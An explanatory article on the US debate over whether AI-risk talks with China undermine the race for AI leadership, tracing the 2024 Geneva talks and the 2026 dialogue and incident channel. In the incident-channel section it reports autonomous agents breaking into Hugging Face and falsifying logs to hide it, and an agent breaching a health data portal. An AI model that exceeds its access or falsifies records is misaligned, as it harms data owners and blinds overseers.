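# The argument that engaging China distracts from winning the AI race

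## What the argument claims and who makes it

The argument that engaging China distracts from winning the AI race comes from race-to-win advocates in the American debate over AI policy, who hold that staying ahead of China should come before other policy aims. Some go further and regard talks with the Chinese government about the dangers of AI as a net loss for the United States. Engagement advocates answer that the country can compete with China and talk with it about AI risks at the same time.

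The dispute became practical in 2026. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing that spring to begin talks on AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. By November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was preparing to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models, and a direct line for AI emergencies, according to the newspaper's *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*.

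### Talks, chips and the trade truce

Risk talks deal with misuse of AI, accidents and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside their operators' instructions and the operators cannot stop them. Official talks are between governments, while Track II talks are between scholars, former officials and company staff, who can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. The objections to talking apply differently to each kind. A Track II meeting takes up no cabinet secretary's time and concedes nothing, but it can carry a greater risk of espionage, because an engineer from an AI company knows more valuable secrets than most diplomats do.

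Much of the dispute is about chips. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes an enormous amount of computing power, which specialised chips supply. American export controls ban the sale of the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the chip restrictions are "the key obstacle to China's AI progress". The restrictions work only if the seller knows who the customer is. A Chinese firm can buy through an affiliate not on the list, or rent time on chips in a third country. In November 2026 the administration issued a rule that requires overseas data centres serving Chinese customers to identify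 their end users.

Distillation is another way around the chip rules. A company sends a rival's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, which gives it some of the rival model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of doing this to American models since at least late 2024. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that the agencies spoke of billions of tokens (the units of data a model processes) and thought the Chinese government might have known.

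The trade truce is separate from the talks on AI risk, and confusing the two weakens much of the argument on both sides. Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists its terms. China agreed to stop the flow of fentanyl precursors, effectively remove its export controls on rare earths, end retaliation against American chip companies and open its market to American farm goods. The United States halved its fentanyl tariffs to 10 percent and suspended for one year a rule extending export controls to the affiliates of listed companies. None of these terms concerns AI risk, but the affiliates rule is an export control, and the United States suspended it more than six months before Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start talking about AI safety. Anyone who blames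 the risk talks for a softer policy on chips therefore has to show that the talks caused it, rather than the truce or Trump's wider effort to win Xi over.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the case against talks runs as follows.

1. Leadership in AI will decide which country is the most powerful.
2. The United States leads, and it could lose the lead.
3. Talks with Beijing about AI risk carry costs. They signal weakness, expose Washington to pressure to slow down, use up the attention of senior officials, blur the purpose of export controls and give Chinese participants a chance to pick up technology.
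4. The benefits are small, because Beijing will not keep commitments that bind it.
5. So the talks should wait until the American lead is larger, or should not happen.

The premises about power and the lead raise the stakes but don't settle any question about diplomacy. An advocate of engagement can accept both and still want an emergency line to Beijing. They can even favour talking now, since a government that is ahead bargains from strength and may not stay ahead for long. The conclusion depends on the comparison of drawbacks and benefits in steps 3 and 4, and public figures have said much less about those steps than about the race itself.

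### Who has said which part

Trump has put the claim about power bluntly. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," he told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, using his new name for AI, and he added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes the passage at length. In the same speech he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, and neither the United States nor China had signed, AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Rejecting international supervision is different from refusing to talk with Xi, whom Trump was due to receive in Washington two days later.

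Bessent gave the most alarming version of the argument at a Breitbart News event on 8 September, where he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He thought the American defence budget would not protect the country if that happened. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Of the public statements, this comes closest to the claim about pressure to slow down, but The Straits Times took his target to be Americans who object to data centres near their homes. His objection also depends on China refusing to pause. A pause that China verifiably joined would remove the objection, and only negotiation could produce one.

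On the same day, Bessent told an audience at Southern Methodist University in Dallas that China could never overtake the United States because its companies merely copy. He likened distillation to copying someone's homework, which never earns a higher mark than the original, according to El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026). The two speeches are hard to reconcile, because a Chinese victory is not much of a danger if copying keeps Chinese firms permanently behind.

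Vice President J. D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). With the warning, he was telling other governments not to buy subsidised technology from authoritarian states, and his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He did not discuss risk talks, though the warning can sound like a verdict on diplomacy with Beijing when quoted out of context.

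*No Substitute for Victory* made a broader attack on engagement in April 2024. It was written by Matt Pottinger, deputity national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who had led the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which carries the essay on its website. The version on the Hudson Institute website accuses the Biden administration of seeking a short-term thaw at the expense of long-term victory, through diplomacy that aims for cooperation but generates "only complacency". The essay claims that engagement does harm across all of China policy. Its idea of victory is also much larger than Trump's. In the passage that appears in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, China's rulers would give up trying to prevail in a hot or cold conflict, and its people would look for models of government that do not rely on repression.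 Even a long lead in AI models would not amount to such a victory. Rush Doshi, who worked on China and Taiwan in the Biden administration, replied that Pottinger and Gallagher lean too heavily on the Cold War and that going on the offensive now makes conflict more likely.

Harding and Smith published their Heritage paper on 11 May 2026, three days before the Beijing summit, and they explain how engagement might do harm more precisely than anyone else here. They argue that Chinese diplomats insist stability depends on American restraint and always hold out the prospect of another high-level meeting, so American officials hold back measures that serve American interests for fear of spoiling it. Harding and Smith call this the engagement trap. The paper discusses AI only in terms of chip exports, the Entity List and distillation, and it contains no argument about risk talks. Harding and Smith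 do not oppose all diplomacy. They accept limited cooperation that advances American interests, and they consider tariff rates, visa procedures and farm purchases fair subjects for bargaining.

The belief that winning the AI race matters extends well beyond the administration and the Republican Party. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, as saying that American prosperity and safety depend on winning it. Sarah Heck, head of public policy at the AI company Anthropic, told a Politico forum in September 2026, "You cannot do safety from second place." Neither remark is an objection to talks. Together, these speakers state most of the argument's premises, but none makes the whole argument, and none claims that risk talks leak technology.

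### No talks, talks without commitments, talks with tighter controls

Three different policies travel under the name of scepticism about engagement.

The simplest version of the argument is that the United States should hold no talks with China. This position has supporters inside the administration. A week before Xi's state visit in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. The newspaper did not name the opponents, but it reported one reason for doubt among top officials, which was that nobody could credibly enforce or verify an agreement. This is an objection to agreements, and it counts against talks only if talks have no other use.

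Under the second policy, American officials meet their Chinese counterparts, exchange views and perhaps set up an emergency line, but accept no limit on what American companies may build. Trump comes closest to this policy, though he has not stated it as a doctrine. He agreed to the talks in Beijing, and in September he repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that regulation would give China an advantage. That month he also called the growing concern over AI dangers a "hoax", which leaves some doubt about how much he wants from the talks.

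Bessent represents the third, which combines talks with tighter controls. According to the Los Angeles Times, he spent months pressing for action against Chinese access to American chips, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also favoured a stricter approach than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did. The new rule came out hours before Bessent left for Asia and his talks with He. Remler read this as a signal that Bessent treats work with Beijing on AI risks as a priority but will not make concessions on chip policy to secure it. Bessent, who gave the race its most apocalyptic description, also conducts the risk talks and evidently sees no contradiction in doing so.

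The distinction affects what each piece of evidence shows. A broken Chinese promise counts against binding agreements but has little bearing on an emergency line. If the United States issues a chip rule during talks, that counts against the claim that talking weakens controls, but it doesn't show that the talks are useful.

Advocates of engagement base their case on the dangers of AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing is increasingly worried about losing control of AI and appears more willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind. Xi named loss of control as a risk in a July 2026 speech. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned that deadlock over the agenda could leave the world with few or no guardrails. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on existential risk from AI, wants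 to go well beyond dialogue, to a verifiable system of mutual monitoring under which neither country builds machines that improve themselves. Elgan, a technology journalist, sees the worst threats as terrorists with AI-designed weapons and AI systems that go wrong, and argues that both give the two governments a reason to work together. Remler, who considers the administration right to be cautious, accepts that the Communist Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI but calls it "a huge leap" to infer that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind.

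### What would count for and against each claim

The claim that AI leadership decides national power is largely a forecast. It would gain support if a country turned an advantage in models into a military or economic advantage that its rival could not offset. It would lose support if AI advances spread quickly to rivals. Elgan argues that American advances reach China through open models, distillation, grey-market access, academic exchange and theft, so racing ahead speeds up both countries. The Straits Times likewise described freely downloadable Chinese models as nearly as powerful as American ones and far cheaper to use. If a lead lasts only months, the leading country has only that long to turn it into a lasting advantage.

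The size of the American lead depends on the measure. RedState supported Trump's claim that the United States is ahead "by a lot" by counting data centres, with 376 in China and between 4,767 and 5,427 in the United States. The count doesn't reflect their size or which chips they hold. The time Chinese developers need to match a given American model is a better guide, and by that measure the United States may not be safely ahead.

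If talks signal weakness, Chinese officials should harden their demands or act more boldly after Washington agrees to meet than they otherwise would. Records that could show this seldom become public. It is easier to observe the opposite pattern, in which American officials tighten controls and Chinese officials still agree to talk. The engagement trap is a separate claim, that American officials hold back to protect talks, and it could be true even if nobody in Beijing thought them weak. Evidence for it would need to come from inside Washington, such as a record of officials shelving a measure to protect a meeting.

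If China were pressing the United States to slow down, the evidence would be a Chinese request for limits on American development, followed by some American movement towards accepting it. In September 2026 the pressure came mostly from within the United States, after an American AI researcher's public warning set off a debate about safety. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". If Beijing had hoped to use American fears to hold American companies back, it would have had reason to encourage those fears, though one statement by a spokesperson proves little about what Chinese negotiators say in private.

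Of the harms attributed to engaging China, lost attention is the easiest to measure, by counting meetings held and decisions delayed. By mid-September 2026 the two governments had not held even the one session that Kennedy said was supposed to take place before Xi's visit, so formal talks had used few working hours. The complaint is stronger when applied to individual officials, because Bessent handles the trade truce, the chip dispute and AI risk, and an hour he spends on one is unavailable for the others.

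On export controls, the decisive evidence would be linkage, meaning progress on AI risk that depends on concessions over chips. American officials say the controls are not negotiable, but Remler expects the Chinese side to raise them anyway. The record up to November 2026 includes some apparent support for the sceptics. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's courtship of Xi, together with advisers who distrust commercial warfare, delayed the new chip rule for months, and Trump himself described one of the two views in his team as "you don't want to insult China". This fits the engagement trap well, but the report links the delay to the leaders' relationship and not to the risk talks. A memo or a witness showing that officials held back a rule for the sake of those talks would support the sceptics more directly.

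Talks leak technology only if the Chinese side learns technical information it did not already have. The large losses that American agencies have alleged happened through distillation, which requires access to a model. A company can get that access by posing as an ordinary customer, and cancelling a meeting between governments would not prevent this. The worry is more reasonable for Track II meetings between working engineers, and for any exchange about how to secure or test a frontier model, where the useful details may also be the sensitive ones.

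The remaining claim is that Beijing will not keep commitments that bind it. Harding and Smith's review of the Busan truce, though hostile, finds a mixed record. China generally did what outsiders could easily check. It suspended certain rules, and by May 2026 it appeared on track to buy the promised soybeans. It did worse where checking was hard. Beijing placed controls on 13 fentanyl precursors and gave American investigators intelligence that their prosecutors called critical, but Harding and Smith see a pattern of episodic enforcement that keeps fentanyl available as a bargaining chip. If this pattern carries over to AI, the obstacle is verification more than bad faith, and how much it matters depends on what the two sides are trying to agree on. A limit on training would need inspectors or some technical substitute for them, whereas either government can check that an emergency line works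 by using it.

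## The Geneva talks of May 2024

The American and Chinese governments held only one official meeting about AI risk before 2026, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It ended without an agreement. Sceptics treat it as proof that Beijing comes to such meetings to complain about chip controls, while advocates of engagement use it to learn how to run a better one. It is also the earliest test of whether an American offer to talk makes the United States look weak.

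### From Woodside to Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to the talks on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the agreement as modest. Neither government had made clear what form the discussions would take, and the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. A day after the summit, The Washington Times (2023) reported that critics were warning Biden not to trust the Chinese government.

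Unofficial contacts had helped put AI on the leaders' agenda. One person involved told DefenseScoop (2024) that without these Track II meetings, AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results, because someone had to prepare officials for such a complicated subject.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in April 2024 to hold the talks. American officials then kept expectations low. One ruled out any technical collaboration or joint frontier research, adding that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). Officials also told reporters that they wanted an exchange of views rather than a particular deliverable, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024).

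Two specialists in technology policy led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. He was joined by officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Both governments give this list, the White House in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry in a summary translated by Geopolitechs.

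The Americans argued that AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy before anyone can enjoy its benefits, and complained about misuse of it, including by China. The Chinese side called for the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI and protested against American restrictions on the Chinese AI industry. Each government published its own summary, and neither announced a decision.

Both summaries left out a disagreement about nuclear weapons. The following month Chhabra told a conference at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, that China did not accept the American position that autonomous systems should have no part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Chinese officials had rejected such limits in Geneva.

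The two governments discussed a second round but never set a date. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent two days with Wang near Beijing. Afterwards he said they had discussed work towards another round, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides had agreed to meet again "at an appropriate time". Neither government gave a reason for the delay in its accounts of the later meetings, but timing was probably much of it. The American presidential election was ten weeks away, and after it Beijing had little reason to start a technical process with a departing administration. Chinese officials also knew by then that another round would gain them nothing on chips.

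Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had done so jointly. The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

### Why Geneva produced so little

Chris McGuire gives the harshest account of the meeting in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations before the 2026 Beijing summit. He says the United States sent leading technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up.

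McGuire led work on US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, so he probably knows a good deal about the Geneva talks that never became public. He also has an interest in his explanation, because it blames China for the poor result of a policy he helped run, and he now campaigns for "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. His account deserves attention, but it needs to be checked against records he did not write.

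Those records support him on the complaints. The Chinese Foreign Ministry publicised its protest over American restrictions, and it would hardly have done so if the subject had been minor. They support him less well on the diplomats, because four of the six Chinese bodies present deal with science, industry, economic planning or internet regulation. The published lists name agencies, not individuals, so a ministry may have sent a generalist who stayed silent, and a diplomat did lead the delegation. But the two Americans in charge were also policy officials, and they brought their own grievances about Chinese behaviour.

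In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) of the Brookings Institution attribute the trouble to a mismatch between the delegations, saying that technical people sat opposite political people and the conversation drifted towards trade. This diagnosis is more hopeful than McGuire's, because governments can fix a mismatch by choosing different delegates. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military applications of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the two governments' summaries, although nuclear weapons evidently came up.

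The Brookings explanation is weak because governments choose delegates to suit their purposes. Three months after the meeting, Karman Lucero, a China specialist at Yale, wrote in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that for Beijing the talks were first about relations with the United States and only then about governing AI. Party leaders regard international talks on AI as too important to leave to technical experts or company bosses, which is why the Foreign Ministry's Americas department took charge. On this view, the mismatch resulted from Beijing's priorities, and more engineers on the Chinese side would have changed the tone of the meeting but not the delegation's instructions. Scott Singer (2026) similarly says in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides expected to have different conversations. He thinks a narrower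 conversation has since become possible because Chinese institutions have begun to take extreme risks seriously and test for them.

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, blames a lack of American bargaining power. Geneva "produced nothing because there was no leverage", he wrote in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* in May 2026. That is an odd description of a meeting at which the Chinese delegation protested about chip controls. Washington already had something Beijing badly wanted, but had announced in advance that it would not trade it. Beall can fairly claim that the pressure has grown. He reports that on a recent visit to Beijing, every Chinese counterpart he met could list the American measures. They complained about export controls, remote access to chips and the Entity List before asking for a shift from competition to managing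 risk. This is one visitor's impression of several private conversations, but it suggests that Chinese advisers were still willing to discuss AI risk despite stronger controls, though they raised chips first, as the delegation had in Geneva.

Chinese accounts of the talks start from the US restrictions. The state newspaper *Global Times* cited observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with AI as a field of competition for holding back cooperation (*China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*). According to Lucero, many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the American approach as disingenuous, or as a gambit to lock China into second place. The dangers the Americans wanted to discuss seemed distant and abstract to them, whereas the chip controls were already hurting Chinese companies. They considered complaints about chips relevant to the talks because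 the controls were China's most concrete AI problem with the United States.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) on the day of the talks that China was taking part to gain insight and influence and to look like a responsible power. It could do all of that without signing anything. The Americans wanted an exchange of views and an open channel. Neither side was seeking an agreement, and the Americans refused to discuss the one concession that might have tempted Beijing into one, so an inconclusive day was the most likely outcome even without a breakdown. McGuire's evidence shows that China wanted to link AI risk to chips, but also that American officials could refuse and still hold the meeting.

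### Whether the offer to talk signalled weakness

An offer to talk reveals weakness only if the observer believes that weak states make such offers more often than strong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of weakness after the offer = odds before it × (chance that a weak state would make the offer ÷ chance that a strong state would)

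Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 20 percent chance that Washington is acting from weakness. If they believe that a weak government would offer talks 60 percent of the time and a strong one 30 percent, the offer should raise their estimate to 33 percent. If they think both kinds of government make offers equally often, their estimate should stay at 20 percent. If they think strong governments make offers twice as often as weak ones, it should fall to about 11 percent. These figures are invented, but whether an offer signals weakness depends on how often Beijing thinks weak and strong governments make one, and proponents of the claim would need evidence of what Beijing thinks.

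If anything, the available evidence points towards the last of these cases. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Anyone who holds that theory will expect the country in front to be the one offering restraint. The experts who suspected a plan to keep China in second place were reasoning the same way. China's conduct over nuclear weapons also fits this theory. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, observes that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls while it is behind.

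However, McGuire reports that the strategists in the same military writings also think arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. When Beall mentioned to a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had spent more than a decade building towards nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied that this had not ended well for the Soviet Union. So Chinese officials may well see concessions as weakness. But an offer to meet is not itself a concession, and the Americans made no concessions on chips in Geneva.

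It isn't clear which side asked for the talks. The Washington Times reported that Biden had sought the AI talks at Woodside. McGuire, who was in a position to know, writes that the Chinese government had long wanted such a dialogue. Both may be true, in which case Beijing had little reason to see the American proposal as a sign of desperation, since it wanted the talks too.

The proposal for AI talks was also one of many. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the two governments had more than 20 channels of communication running again by Xi's last meeting with Biden. Offering to discuss AI as well as drugs, climate and military accidents reveals little about an administration's strength. Sceptics can point out that Beijing cares about appearing to be courted. In the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting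 Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a Chinese spokesperson said Xi had held the Lima meeting "upon request". The phrase flattered Xi, but it referred to the presidents' meeting and not the AI talks.

American chip policy gave Chinese officials better evidence of Washington's resolve than an invitation could. On 17 October 2023, four weeks before the Woodside summit, the Commerce Department extended its controls to processors that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, it restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI processors need. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Between the two rules, Sullivan defended the controls in Beijing and Biden defended them to Xi in person.

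The dates are consistent with two accounts of the engagement trap. The talks may have had no effect on the December rule, or officials may have had it ready earlier and waited until the presidents had met. The October rule is some evidence against the second account, because Washington issued it only weeks before the Woodside summit, which was much easier to spoil than the later meeting.

China's public demands stayed much the same after the Geneva talks, though they should have grown if the talks had made Washington look weak. Chinese officials protested about restrictions in May, and in August Wang urged Sullivan to end the suppression of China in trade and technology. When a reporter asked Sullivan at the time what the Chinese side had said about the controls, he replied that its private position was consistent with its public one. Xi raised the subject again in November, and Biden gave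 the usual answer. Sullivan told reporters that there was "nothing surprising" about Xi raising it, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

Beijing acted more aggressively on 3 December 2024, when it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. But the ban came a day after the new American chip rule and almost seven months after the Geneva talks, so it was much more likely to be retaliation for the rule. Chinese officials had refused to accept the American position on nuclear weapons in Geneva, but they moved towards it within six months. One episode cannot show that offers to talk never look weak, and Chinese officials may have made sharper demands in private than Sullivan disclosed. Still, the public record of 2024 contains no sign of the reaction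 one would expect if the sceptics were right.

### What the nuclear statement is worth

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The commitment includes no inspections or penalties, and the leaders did not define human control. On a plain reading, a president who orders a launch because an AI system has reported incoming missiles has still made the decision.

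The United States gave up nothing by agreeing to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because that was already its policy. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to declare the same policy since before the Geneva talks. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Outsiders know less about China's plans, so it is harder to be certain that China gave up nothing. But Xi Jinping keeps tight personal control of the armed forces, which gives him reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the United States does.

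The statement also leaves both countries free to build AI systems that might shift the nuclear balance. AI can sift large volumes of sensor data to track mobile missiles and submarines, according to congressional testimony described by The Washington Times. A country that could find its rival's hidden weapons might hope to destroy them in a first strike. Chinese military writers have worried about this threat to their own forces.

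MacCarthy and Schonander therefore regard the statement as parallel restraint rather than a bargain. Neither country's policy depended on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy itself.

Even so, Chinese officials had changed what they were willing to say. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to join a declaration in Seoul with a similar pledge, and asked what had happened. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today." How much the Geneva talks contributed to the change is uncertain. The White House described the statement as building on the AI dialogue, and Chhabra and his colleagues had raised the subject there, but American diplomats were also pressing it elsewhere. The sequence of events shows at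 most that the talks gave Washington another place to make its case and did not stop Beijing from accepting it.

Sullivan justified the statement as a foundation. He said the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but the step's value depends on later ones, and the Biden administration left office without holding another round of AI talks.

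McGuire calls the statement sensible and important but denies that it is a template. Harder agreements on AI safety would probably constrain China's development of AI, and he thinks Beijing is far less likely to accept such limits. He also believes that nuclear launch is probably "a class of one" even among military uses, because he sees no other capability for which both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. His reasoning is persuasive for agreements that would limit development, since a promise that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence that a government will make or keep one that does. It applies much less to an exchange of testing methods, which would not require China to build less.

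Some of McGuire's former colleagues in government seem to share his pessimism about other topics. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with Chinese officials to rate twelve possible subjects for an AI safety dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Six people from Track II and AI safety work were more optimistic about nearly every subject. Both groups were tiny, and Kimmel recruited them mostly through personal contacts.

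## The superintelligence dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to open a dialogue, then to set up an emergency channel, and finally, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Those months are the best available test of the complaint that talks use up senior officials' limited time and attention, because the people who ran the talks were also managing a trade truce and a dispute over chips.

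### From Beijing to Washington

The first agreement came during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. He and Xi talked for two hours and fifteen minutes, and the main results were Chinese commitments on soybeans, energy and aircraft (Asia Times, 2026). Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the two countries would also set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. Five days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments, according to the AFP report in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Guo spoke of promoting AI development and governance, a much broader subject than Bessent's. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University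 thought the talks might even cover AI's effect on youth employment, and suggested that leaving chip exports to other meetings would improve the atmosphere.

Guo's statement put the agreement on the official record, but the governments had agreed only to talk and had not yet settled the topics. Bessent still ranked the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to *China US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

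Little happened in public over the summer. Quartz (2026) reported that the Chinese ministry had made no further comment by late July. Around the same time, Reuters learned of plans for a session in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials had two brief contacts before the planned session. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Bessent had "limited" exchanges about AI at a G20 finance meeting the same week, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

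The September session took place in Manhattan on Sunday the 20th, in rooms lent by the bank JPMorgan. Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Lower-ranking officials continued the talks into Monday. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, but the Chinese side gave no public answer to the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

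Beijing accepted the idea within the week. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of outcomes. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The two sides agree to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), used almost the same language but called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but kept to its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

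The dialogue and the channel are therefore written commitments, and the two versions match, which is more than the Geneva talks achieved. They require only that each government take part in an exchange of views and help create a channel. Neither text sets a deadline for the channel or obliges anyone to report anything through it.

### What the incident channel leaves open

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after the Washington summit, nobody outside the two governments could tell which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The American broadcaster VOA asked several specialists how the channel might work, and their answers show that much remains to be negotiated.

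Recent accidents suggest what the channel might have to handle. Nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that used OpenAI models to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If another such agent got into a hospital network in Guangzhou, Washington could warn Beijing only after the company that lost control of the agent had told the American government. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said both countries would need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents before they could promise to notify each other.

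They would then need a threshold for issuing warnings. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the Guangzhou case, the American side would have to give a warning under Triolo's test as soon as it learned of the break-in, but under Chan's it might not have to until the hospital's systems failed. A low threshold gives earlier warnings and many more of them, including some that embarrass American companies for no practical gain. Bessent's description of the channel could fit either test. He spoke of serious incidents in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*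 (2026).

The choice of staff depends on the kind of incident. Triolo expected dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. An engineer who can read system logs is the right person to explain a runaway agent. Melanie Sisson, a security specialist at Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. That requires an official who can contact a president at any hour.

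Disclosure may be the hardest part to settle. A useful warning would explain how the agent got in and how to stop it, but that explanation could also expose a security flaw or the abilities of an unreleased model. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Sisson separated accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, but a government that has launched an attack has a strong reason to report it as an accident. Without some way to check the claim, the recipient of a warning could not tell whether the incident was intentional.

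### The Shenzhen understanding

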